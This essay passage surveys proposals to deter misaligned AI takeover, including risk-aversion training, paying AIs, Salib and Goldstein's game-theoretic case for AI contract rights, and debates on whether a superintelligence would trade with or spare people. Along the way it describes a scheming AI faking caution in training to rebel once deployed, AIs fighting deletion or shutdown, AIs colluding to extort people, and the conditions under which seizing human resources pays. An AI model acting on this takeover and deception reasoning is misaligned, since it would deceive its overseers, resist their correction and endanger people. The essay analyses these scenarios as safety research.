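The Qwen scores also come from the best of twelve versions of each model. On the original questions, the average Qwen version learned much less than the average Gemma one. Elliott Thornley co-wrote the proposal and is an author of both experiments, so independent replication would be useful.

Training for caution can change other traits too. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that a model trained to be cautious might also become timid or unambitious in other ways. Dhoot and colleagues found only modest changes in the models' interest in power, but all four models came to prefer quick rewards to larger, later ones. Such impatience could give an AI less reason to spend years preparing a takeover, but it could also make the AI less interested in a deal that puts money in a foundation for it to spend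 years from now.

### An AI that fakes its caution

None of the models in the experiments had a hidden goal to protect. Suppose an AI that wants the whole universe understands its situation before the risk training begins. It can work out which answers its trainers want, choose the sure $40 every time, and attack when it has a real opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill concede that an AI like this would survive their training and rebel once deployed. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* finds it somewhat implausible that the training would generalize as hoped in an AI that was already badly misaligned.

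The proposal is useful only if alignment training has failed and risk training has worked. There may be few such cases if a scheming AI undermines both kinds of training.

Thornley and MacAskill give three reasons why training an AI to be risk-averse could succeed where training it to be aligned fails. A trainer can check a choice between two gambles with a calculator, but may be unable to tell whether an AI that wrote a million lines of code followed its instructions. Developers would also have much more room for error. Perhaps only one of the goals that would make an AI perform well in training is the one its developers intended, but an AI with any of the others could still be safe if it valued resources in a risk-averse way. And risk aversion may be quick to learn. Thornley and MacAskill cite an experiment in which a single pass over 32 examples made OpenAI's GPT-4o choose cautiously between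 gambles and describe itself as risk-averse.

A broad target makes it likelier that training an open and compliant system will make it safe, but it doesn't help with a system that only pretends to be safe. The argument from speed is better suited to that case, since an AI that became risk-averse before it understood its situation would have no reason to pretend. Thornley and MacAskill admit that they can only speculate about whether an AI would learn in that order. A trait that 32 examples can instill may also be easy to remove with later training.

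### Whether the preference would last

Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI could prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe without being inconsistent. The preference looks foolish, and a clever AI might come to think so too, but it would have no inconsistency to correct. Its choices satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, so nobody could offer it a series of trades that it would like individually but that would be certain to leave it poorer.

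Considering many gambles at once can persuade other kinds of risk-averse agent to take risks, because wins and losses tend to even out, but it does not persuade an agent with constant absolute risk aversion. With α at 0.01, an even chance of $100 is worth about $38 to the AI, and a thousand independent gambles like it are worth about $38,000. If the AI would rather have a sure $40 than one gamble, it would also rather have a sure $40,000 than all thousand. An AI with this preference therefore need not lose it on reflection. However, a real AI would only approximate the formula and might have other drives that conflict with this preference.

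The same formula makes an AI strongly averse to losses. With α at 0.01, losing $500 is about 147 times as bad for the AI as gaining the whole universe is good. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that cares only about human welfare and might try to wipe people out to rule out an even worse fate for them. Payment helps, because the AI could use the money to soften a disaster, but it does not fully solve the problem. If the AI were 90 percent sure of receiving and spending its pay even in a catastrophe, it would follow instructions that made catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. For instructions that made it a thousand times as likely, the AI would have to be 99.9 percent sure. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

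An AI that works for small payments from the company might also accept them from someone else. Thornley and MacAskill argue that a criminal or a rival AI would find it hard to outbid the company. If the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that the company will pay it $394 and at most a 50 percent chance that the outsider will pay at all, it stays with the company however much the outsider offers. This protection disappears if the AI trusts the outsider more than the company to pay.

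### Which AIs the proposal covers

Thornley and MacAskill claim that small payments would stop misaligned AIs from rebelling if the AIs are risk-averse and think they are more likely to be paid for cooperating than to win by rebelling. These conditions cover what Salib and Goldstein call low-power AIs and much of their moderate-power class, including AIs that expect to win if they attack.

The claim doesn't cover high-power AIs, which would probably be more confident of winning than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill expect weaker AIs to come first, possibly the same AI at an earlier stage of training, when it might suspect that any chance to escape was a test. They hope to pay those weaker AIs to help align the stronger ones.

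*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* has a more modest goal. It focuses mainly on an AI that largely wants to help and cannot yet plausibly overpower its developers, but is so eager to score well that its safety research is too sloppy to be useful. Giving it the high score it wants might let it do the research properly.

Some critics doubt that paying AIs not to rebel is desirable, even when it works. An AI that attempts a hopeless takeover gives people a warning. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a commenter suggests that such attempts might reduce the overall danger, whereas cautious AIs might do nothing, or take deals, until later AIs take over. A reader of Forethought's newsletter likewise worries that a paid AI would rebel only when nobody could stop it.

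A reply in the comments on *Risk-Averse AIs* puts the AI's chance of success in a takeover attempt at more than 1 percent, which is a large risk to accept for the sake of a warning. An attempt would also have to get quite far before it convinced anyone, and by then its chance of success would be higher. According to the reply to the newsletter's reader, paying an AI to produce compelling evidence of its own misalignment would provide a warning without the damage. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks deals give much less clear evidence than a failed takeover does. An AI that confesses for money has a reason to confess whether or not it is misaligned, so its developers would need some way to check its claims.

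## Decent treatment compared with enforceable rights

The calculations so far have covered only the AI's choice between accepting an offer and revolting, but people have a choice too. A company that offers to protect or pay a misaligned AI could delete it instead, and an AI that expects deletion has little use for the offer. Salib and Goldstein model both choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. They conclude that decent treatment alone would do little for human safety, which is surprising because fear of deletion is one of the main reasons they expect an AI to fight. In their model, the right to make small, enforceable contracts improves safety far more.

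### Why both sides attack

The model has two players, people and a moderately powerful AI, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. People attack the AI if they shut it down, retrain it or control it so tightly that it can't pursue its own goals. The AI attacks people if it tries to stop them from pursuing theirs. Each side has reason to make its attack as complete as possible, because a damaged opponent could recover and strike back. For example, if an AI killed only the chief executive who planned to shut it down, everyone else could still attack it.

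Existing law encourages the company and the AI to attack each other. An AI belongs to the company that made it, which may delete or rewrite a misaligned model like any other faulty program. If the AI resisted, governments would almost certainly side with the company. The company would benefit from replacing the model, while other people would bear much of the danger if the AI fought back.

Salib and Goldstein give each outcome a value for each side. In every cell below, the first number is what the AI gets and the second is what people get.

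| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The units are arbitrary, but the order of the payoffs reflects assumptions about conflict. A side that attacks an unprepared opponent wins everything that survives. Fighting destroys value, so the two sides together have 6,000 if they leave each other alone, 5,000 after a one-sided attack and 2,000 after a war. If the other side is going to attack, fighting is better than doing nothing.

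With these numbers, the AI does better by attacking, whatever people do. If they attack, it gets 1,000 rather than 0, and if they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 rather than 3,000. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, played once. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side could gain by changing its own choice alone.

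Threatening the AI with a fine or a criminal penalty would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing more to fear. Salib and Goldstein therefore ask what people could give an AI instead.

They acknowledge that they are assuming a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a one-sided attack were worth only 2,500, for example, leaving each other alone would already be an equilibrium. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because many conflicts seem to fit it and partly because it is the hardest case to escape.

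### What decent treatment changes

Suppose the law forbids people from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent, but still lets them keep it working for them nearly all the time, which Salib and Goldstein call exploiting it. The AI can either attack or obey.

| | People exploit the AI | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

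The new protections change only the bottom-left cell. An AI that obeyed while people exploited it used to get nothing, and people got 5,000. Now 1,500 of that goes to the AI. When people exploit it, the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. People get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. Neither side would gain by changing its choice alone, and both do better than they would in a war.

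Under this peace, people are safe only while they go on exploiting the AI. If they became kinder and left it to its own projects, it would do better to attack, because it would get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking.

The peace is also fragile. The protections have to give the AI more than 1,000, or it would rather attack. They also have to leave people more than 3,000, or people would rather leave the AI alone, and then it would attack. Together the two sides need more than 4,000. A one-sided attack worth 5,000 provides enough for both, but Salib and Goldstein then lower that figure to 3,999, as if attacks did slightly more damage. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, since 3,999 is more than 3,000, but no division can satisfy both sides. The same is true of any figure between 3,000 and 4,000.

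This result depends on the assumption that whatever the AI gains from protection, people lose. That may be roughly right for computing time, since time that one side uses is unavailable to the other. It is less plausible for storage, because keeping a retired model's weights costs a company little, and an AI that cared about its own survival might value it highly. Suppose each unit that people gave up were worth 1.1 units to the AI. A protection that took 950 units from people would then give the AI 1,045 and leave people with 3,049, and the peace would survive even if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999. If an attack were worth only 3,200, however, each unit people gave up would have to be worth more than five to the AI. Protections that take little from people but matter a lot to an AI could therefore work in more cases than Salib and Goldstein allow, though nobody knows which protections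 an AI would value that much.

Their other objection is that an AI might not believe the promise. People could grant the protections to prevent an attack, then withdraw them once they felt safe. More generous protections are harder to believe because people would gain more by withdrawing them. An AI that expects a withdrawal faces the payoffs in the first table again, so it attacks, and people who foresee this attack too. If people expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack while they still can.

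Salib and Goldstein point to how people treat animals. Many animals can suffer, and some laws protect them from cruelty, but factory farming is legal and common, and consumers will pay little to prevent it. People have a poor record of granting rights out of kindness alone when doing so requires sacrifice.

Salib and Goldstein advise even people who care about AIs for their own sake to put less weight on decent treatment. Philosophers disagree about what makes a being's welfare matter, and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness, so a law based on one theory could fail to protect an AI that suffers. An AI with contract and property rights could pursue whatever was good for it without anyone settling those questions first.

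### What one developer has promised

The clearest promises a developer has made to its own models so far are a form of decent treatment. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of later models that it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model at retirement and store a report with the weights.

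In the Bluesky thread *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process*, Kellogg (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of a trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were generally neutral about its retirement. They included requests that Anthropic make the interviews standard and give more support to users who had come to value particular models.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. According to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it was the first model to go through the full retirement process. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company then made an exception for it. Paying subscribers can still use the model, and it was to publish a weekly essay in a newsletter for at least three months. Anthropic reviews the essays but does not edit them.

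Other models do not get this. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it retires models because the cost of keeping them publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still described retirement as normal practice and expressed a hope of making past models available again at some point.

Storage protects a model from deletion, and an interview gives it a chance to state its preferences. The newsletter gives Opus 3 something closer to an activity of its own, but as an exception rather than as compensation for work it had agreed to do. None of these measures is an enforceable right, and the promise to store a model lasts only as long as the company exists.

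Anthropic calls storing model weights a small, low-cost first step. Its promise to store them is easier to believe because breaking it would save the company little. But the promise covers every publicly released model, apparently regardless of how the model behaves, so it gives an AI little extra reason not to attack.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

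### How contracts could change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose that people and AIs make ordinary contracts, each small enough for a court to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. They reject a contract not to attack each other because nobody could enforce it. If the AI broke that contract and won, there would be no working court left, and perhaps nobody left to bring a case.

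Even a simple sale can be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. If both keep the agreement, each ends up with 3. But a buyer who takes the goods without paying does better, and so does a seller who takes the money without delivering. A court changes this by making the cheat pay what was promised, plus some of the costs of the case. In the table, the buyer's result comes first.

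| What happens | Without an enforceable contract | With an enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Seller delivers, buyer doesn't pay | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller doesn't deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a court, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so sensible people would not make the deal. If a court can enforce the agreement, keeping it is the better choice in every case, and both sides end up better off than they would be without a deal.

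An AI would need other rights to make its contracts worth anything. Without property rights, its owner could take whatever it earned. Without the right to sue over injuries, people could threaten to damage it unless it accepted bad terms. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which used the threat of prosecution to extort money from wealthy Jewish merchants. Foreign traders couldn't recover loans from merchants the Inquisition had imprisoned, so they traded less with all Portuguese merchants.

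An AI without a vote might still worry that people would tax away everything it earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies cannot vote either, but few governments tax them that heavily, because doing so would destroy the trade that makes these companies useful.

A single trade at 3 is no match for an attack worth 5,000. But an attack happens once, and trade can continue. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001, and the first table becomes this one:

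| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

If an AI could make enforceable contracts, the AI and people would each do better to trade when they expected the other to trade. Unlike protection from deletion, contracts create new value in each round, so people would lose by withdrawing the AI's rights. Contracts would also make punishment possible. A court could fine an AI that had money or bar it from some kinds of business, matching the penalty to the offense.

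Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In one review of research on trade and war, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. But the people in these cases continued to need one another, so the evidence applies less to a partner that might one day be able to take everything at little risk.

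### How much trade it would take

The figure of 1,667 rounds treats a gain years from now as being worth as much as a gain today. An AI might not expect to be around to collect it, since its developer could replace it or the law could change. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. The expected value of trading for as long as possible is

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

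The total from trade is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, which means the chance that trade stops after any given round is below 0.06 percent. Salib and Goldstein note that they leave out discounting, and they think including it would generally only increase the number of rounds before trade becomes the better option. That is true if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is lower, the total never reaches 5,000, however long trade continues. At 0.999, for example, it never passes 3,000.

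How secure trade must be for an AI to prefer it to attack depends on how often the two sides trade. If they made one deal a day, trading would be worth more than attacking as long as the chance of trade stopping within a year was below about 20 percent. With one deal a week, that chance would have to be below about 3 percent. With a hundred deals a day, an attack would be worth less than 17 days of trade, so even an AI that was fairly unsure trade would last would prefer to trade. An AI with many customers is therefore a much better candidate for peace than one that makes an occasional deal with its developer.

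The comparison also treats victory as a one-time gain, but an AI that had seized everything could go on producing with it. For trade to be the better choice over the long run, it would have to bring the AI more than the AI could make alone with all the world's resources. That depends on whether human work would still be useful to it.

Cooperation also requires that there be no known last round, as Salib and Goldstein say, because an expected end can make it unravel from the end backwards. Their appendix seems to show cooperation surviving in a game of just three rounds, but the model counts the payoff from a one-sided attack as the attacker's total, replacing whatever it earned before. That payoff is 10, while a mutual attack yields 2 each and each round of trade yields 4, so three rounds of trade yield 12. Likewise, in the main model, an AI that had earned 4,800 from trade and then attacked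 would end up with 5,000 rather than 9,800.

An AI that won would presumably keep its earnings. Attacking in the third round of the appendix game would then add 10 and trading would add 4, so the AI would attack. The 0.9994 condition avoids this problem because it compares only what the AI can still gain.

### Why each side needs assurance

Trade can fail even when it pays more than a one-sided attack, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium in the contract game. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate only if the other will.

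The numbers show how much assurance each side needs. Suppose the AI thinks there is a chance r that people will trade rather than attack, and that lasting trade is worth C to it. If it trades, it can expect r × C. If it attacks, it can expect r × 5,000 + (1 − r) × 1,000. Trade is better when

r > 1,000 / (C − 4,000)

| Rounds of trade expected | Value of trade to each side (C) | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
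|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

Trade first yields the AI more than attack at 1,667 rounds, but even then a one-in-a-thousand doubt that people will trade is enough to make it attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that the larger gains from trade point to cooperation as the rational choice. By their own numbers, that argument becomes strong only beyond 2,000 rounds, when an AI that thinks people are equally likely to trade or attack would choose to trade.

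Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could provide assurance by granting the rights early, while AIs still have little power. People could force such AIs to work for them, so giving up a share of the gains would be a way of showing that they meant to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights as soon as an AI could use them to its own advantage. Present AIs still make foolish bargains, and the law lets children cancel most of their contracts because they do the same. In one case Salib and Goldstein cite, a customer talked a company's chatbot into an 80 percent discount on an £8,000 order.

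Salib and Goldstein doubt that companies would start trading with AIs without a change in the law, even if trade would be very profitable. Judges are unlikely to enforce a contract with something the law treats as property, and few companies would choose to give an obsolete model its own bank account.

One of their reassurances to people makes the AI's position less secure. They respond to the worry that early rights could be hard to take back by arguing that if AIs tried to seize power and failed, people would unite against sharing the world with them, and the rights would probably not stand in the way. A well-behaved AI could therefore lose its property because of what another AI did, and it would have to consider that risk when judging whether people would keep trading.

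### Whether two players are enough

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a self-described unfinished draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Salib and Goldstein's model illuminating but too simple. It argues that the first advanced AIs would face particular companies and governments rather than a single "humanity", and that each side would have more options than all-out attack and doing nothing. Salib and Goldstein follow older models of war, which treat a whole country as one player. They also think that many copies of an AI with the same goals might well act as one.

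An AI is harder to reassure when several parties could each destroy it. Suppose ten companies and governments had that power, and the AI thought each was 95 percent likely to leave it alone. If their decisions were independent, it would be only about 60 percent sure that all ten would leave it alone.

The draft also changes the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein's first table describes two sides that don't yet depend on each other, whereas the draft predicts that advanced AIs will emerge in an economy that already relies on them. The draft keeps the single round, in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone, and considers two levels of dependence.

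| What happens | Moderate dependence | Deep dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 500, 500 | 500, 500 |
| Only the AI attacks | 4,000, 0 | 3,000, 0 |
| Only people attack | 0, 3,000 | 0, 2,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,500, 3,500 | 4,000, 4,000 |

With moderate dependence, people would rather have peace than attack an AI that leaves them alone. But the AI still gains by attacking, and that is enough to prevent peace. People expect an attack and strike too, and each side gets a payoff of 500.

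With deep dependence, the AI relies on people to run and expand its data centers, and it would lose 1,000 by attacking a peaceful partner. Peace is then an equilibrium even in a single round with no courts or contracts. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, but to choose peace, the AI needs to be only more than a third sure that people won't attack, and people only more than a fifth sure that the AI won't. These payoffs are invented, like those in the original model. They suggest that rights might do little for peace while the economic ties they produce are still shallow.

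### The case for granting AIs freedom

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett goes further than Salib and Goldstein. He would consider granting AIs that ask for autonomy many of the rights of adult humans, including ownership of themselves, with the long-term aim of bringing them into the legal system. He expects the first misaligned AIs with long-term plans to be too weak to take over the world. Because people could shut them down or change their goals at any time, he expects these AIs to try to escape or to persuade people to free them.

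If people respond only with tighter control, Barnett expects a lasting arms race, in which AIs get better at deceiving people and people get better at catching them. An AI with legal freedom could pursue its goals openly and would have less to hide. He does not propose abandoning control, and he thinks it would be unwise to grant every right an AI requests. He adds that people would lose little by granting this freedom if alignment turned out to be easy, because an aligned AI could donate its income to them.

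One commenter compares letting AIs own property to ending burglary by giving burglars the money. The commenter argues that whatever the law forbids, an AI that wants it will look for ways to get it. An AI that wants paperclips could make some without owning property, and more if it owned property, but it might make still more if it could also start a pandemic without getting caught. Letting it own property would remove only one of its reasons to deceive.

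Barnett replies that differences in values don't by themselves cause war or crime. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents fight because they fail to reach a bargain both would prefer. A paperclip-making AI of roughly human ability would risk imprisonment or deactivation if it stole, and could buy paperclips safely if it were free to trade. Barnett accepts that an AI that valued stealing for its own sake would be an exception, but expects such AIs to be rare.

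The two also disagree about why people obey rules. The commenter thinks almost everyone has an innate wish to fit in, which keeps most police officers and judges honest. In the commenter's view, a society made up mostly of sociopaths could not rely on its courts in the same way. Barnett thinks people learned to respect property and contracts because doing so worked. He says cheating also spreads when it works, as it has among students using ChatGPT, until institutions adapt.

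The commenter's objection reveals a gap in the contract game, which assumes that every cheater ends up in court. Suppose courts catch only some of them. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets 5 if nobody catches him and 2 if the court does, compared with 3 for dealing honestly. Honesty is then the better choice only if the court catches more than two-thirds of cheaters. In the commenter's example of a secret pandemic, the AI has a 40 percent chance of getting caught. At that rate, cheating in the contract game would bring 3.8 on average. If a heavier penalty left caught cheaters with nothing, cheating and honesty would be worth the same at 40 percent, and the loss of future business would make honesty the better choice.

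In the discussion, another commenter suggests that companies and countries are already about as ruthless as future AIs might be, and that institutions have made them somewhat cooperative. The skeptical commenter answers that companies capture their regulators and hide the harm their products do, and that the people who run companies, unlike an AI, need breathable air.

A more serious possibility is that AIs might bargain with one another, leave people out, and agree to take everything people own. The commenter points out that people could then avoid a war only by giving in to extortion, and that the terms would get worse as the AIs had less to lose from fighting. Barnett concedes that this could happen, but he doesn't think it would leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would add so much to the economy. He would settle for a comfortable retirement for humanity,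 though he says he has not fully defended this view. That retirement would last only as long as the AIs respected property that people could no longer defend.

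## Whether a far more capable AI would still gain from trading with people

An AI that could take everything people own might still choose not to if it gained more by trading with them. In the contract game, each round of trade is worth 3 to the AI, however capable it becomes. Salib and Goldstein accept that real trade might not keep its value as AI becomes more capable. If people ran out of things to offer, even an AI with full legal rights would do best to seize their resources.

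An AI could trade for things people own, such as land or computers, if it had better uses for them. Those deals would end once it had bought everything it valued more than people did. After that, peace would depend on people's work still being worth something to the AI.

People might stay better than AIs at some jobs for longer than most forecasters expect. Salib and Goldstein mention folding laundry, which robots still did badly in the demonstrations they cite, and delicate work that robot hands may do less well than human ones. They also speculate that an AI trained on human writing might prefer to have people do certain jobs. But they expect AIs eventually to become more efficient than people at every job that AIs value. Their case for lasting trade therefore rests on comparative advantage, which doesn't require people to be better than AIs at anything.

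### Leaving a job to a less capable partner

Salib and Goldstein begin with the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice would lose $500 of billing by doing the return herself, so she hires Betty, even though Betty is slower.

They then imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Suppose it has 100 hours of computing time a day, and its computers need 200 repairs a day, which it can do by controlling robots. The numbers are invented.

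| | Primes found in an hour | Repairs done in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, using an hour of computing time | 50 | 10 |
| A person | 1 | 2 |

The AI is better than people at both repairs and finding primes. If it does the repairs itself, they take 20 hours of computing time, and it finds 4,000 primes in the other 80. If people do the repairs in exchange for a vaccine design that takes the AI 5 hours to compute, it has 95 hours left and finds 4,750 primes. The repairs take people 100 hours, in which they could have found only 100 primes, and they get a vaccine they might not have been able to design themselves.

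Salib and Goldstein say this kind of trade can continue however intelligent the AI becomes, provided that human workers use little of the resource that limits the AI and that the AI gives up a lot by diverting any of that resource to other jobs. The prime-hunting AI meets the second condition because there are infinitely many primes, so it always has a use for more computing time. An AI with a goal it could finish would not meet that condition, though once finished it would also have less reason to seize anything.

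The first condition depends on what the AI is short of. It is unlikely to be short of time, because it can copy itself. If it is short of computer chips, it has good reason to hire people, who don't need advanced chips to live, and it can pay them in energy or medicine. If it is short of energy, people compete with it, because they need energy to stay alive and by assumption the AI can do their jobs with less. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

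They reply that a powerful AI might escape the energy shortage, for example by helping to build fusion reactors, and then find that chips were the limit again. They expect more powerful AIs in general to face fewer limits that bring them into conflict with people. But an AI can also end a chip shortage by building more factories, and each new chip needs power. Whether trade lasts therefore depends on which shortage is harder to end. More chips can be made, but Earth's land and the sunlight that reaches it are fixed, which suggests that a growing AI would eventually compete with people for something they need.

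### When taking pays more than trading

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic of comparative advantage. In a 2024 thread, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he works through an example of two countries that both save labor by trading hotdogs for buns. He objects that the arithmetic assumes both sides' workers go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their work didn't always pay for their hay. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but Native American land could be worth more to Europeans than Native American labor.

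The prime-hunting AI faces the same comparison. If it hires people, it has 95 hours a day for finding primes. If it instead takes the land and power that support those workers, it can run more computers but must do the repairs itself. Suppose the extra computers add s hours of computing time a day. The AI then has 80 + s hours for primes, ignoring repairs to the new computers, so taking beats trading if s is more than 15. If the AI is short of chips, s might be close to zero, because it has no spare computers to run on the power it takes. If it is short of energy, s could be far above 15.

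Salib and Goldstein argue that trade generally becomes more valuable as an AI becomes more powerful, because the AI gives up more by doing minor jobs itself. The total gain from trade does grow, but an AI that accomplishes more in each hour also gains more from every hour it seizes.

| How the AI changes | Extra primes a day from hiring people | Seized computing time that would make taking pay more |
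|---|---|---|
| As above | 750 | More than 15 hours a day |
| Ten times better at finding primes | 7,500 | More than 15 hours a day |
| Ten times better at everything | 750 | More than 1.5 hours a day |

In the second row, trade is worth ten times as much, but the AI is as tempted to seize the workers' resources as before. In the last row, the AI could do the repairs itself in 2 hours, and the vaccine design takes it half an hour. Hiring people saves it only 1.5 hours, so it would break the peace for a tenth of the gain it required before. An AI doesn't become more peaceful when it gets better at its main goal, and it becomes less peaceful when it gets better at the jobs it leaves to people.

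*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an online essay, has a more extreme example, in which a person can make a hundred cat videos a day and the universe will last only one day. The AI would try to seize the person's resources even with a one-in-fifty-thousand chance of success, which implies that it could use them to make more than five million videos. The essay concludes that comparative advantage leads an AI to trade with people if they can already protect their property, but does not itself protect them.

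Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* that people keep cows partly because nobody can yet take a cow apart and build something more useful from the pieces. Likewise, he argues, an AI capable enough to "rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner" would do so instead of trading with people. He adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, so an AI would have a reason to get rid of them even if their resources were worth little to it. A commenter replies that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to each person, which would take little energy compared with what people's bodies use.

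None of these comparisons includes what an AI could lose in a fight, and that risk may be what keeps it from taking resources that are worth more than the trade.

### What economists expect to happen to wages

Economists who study full automation ask the closely related question of whether people's work will earn enough to keep them alive. If it doesn't, the food, land and energy that support a worker would produce more in another use. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but that the pay for that job can still be too low to live on.

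Matthew Barnett, who also made the case for granting AIs freedom, thinks this is where wages will probably end up. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He uses a standard formula:

output = technology × L^a × K^b × W^c

L is labor, including the labor of AIs, K is capital such as factories, and W is land or another resource in fixed supply. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output. If labor and capital both grow N-fold while land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by N^(−c). If c is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion cuts wages in half, and a millionfold expansion cuts them to a quarter.

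Barnett thinks it plausible that better technology would more than make up for this for many years, but he doesn't think it could do so forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In an economy without AIs, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labor becomes scarce. AIs that run on less energy than a person needs would remove that floor. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

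In other models, people have more left to do. In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) finds that AIs eventually do all the work that growth depends on but may leave some other work to people. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of today's work may never be worth automating, because computing power will go to more critical tasks. In his model, wages settle at the value of the computing time needed to do the same work. The same limit applies to the prime-hunting AI, which would never trade more than 20 hours of computing time for repairs it could do in 20. Restrepo's model supports Salib and Goldstein's claim that an AI short of chips would go on hiring people. But labor's share of all income falls to zero in the model, and the limit on wages doesn't depend on what a worker needs to live.

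Human labor could stay valuable if machines could never do one essential job. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that output depends on both mental and physical work, and that one essential physical task always needs a person. Labor's share of income then stays constant as computing power grows without limit. If physical work has a weight of 20 percent in the formula, workers keep 20 percent of a growing total. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) uses a different formula, and wages fall to zero. An AI that needed people for one task would have a strong reason to keep them alive, but a powerful enough AI could force them to work instead of paying them.

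In *Life after work*, an essay on the blog of Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as their wages collapse, because they will also have income from investments. That would be good for people whose property was safe, but the more people lived on what they owned rather than on their work, the more reason an AI would have to attack them. It could seize a factory or a field and keep all the value of owning it, whereas it would lose the work of anyone it killed.

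### What it would cost to spare people

An AI might give up so little by sparing people that it would do so without getting anything in return. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. The main drawback of keeping Earth livable would be delay, since industry growing at full speed would wreck the climate, and he thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He argues that most societies would spend much more than that on goals they hardly care about, such as being kind to fictional characters.

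Yudkowsky agrees that keeping people alive would take few of a superintelligence's resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive could live on 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The disagreement is over whether an AI would care to do it. Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI could end up caring slightly about the civilization that made it, and that nobody can be confident it wouldn't. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling people, but expects it to build its own improved version rather than keep existing people.

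Caring a little may not be enough either. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that sparing people would take well under a billionth of an AI's long-run resources. A commenter who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents objected that this means buying only peaches, not spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that slightly valued Earth might prefer one more galaxy, even if it already had a billion. The reply is that caring can also mean being willing to give up a little. Few people would kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy, even if they had no special fondness for its inhabitants.

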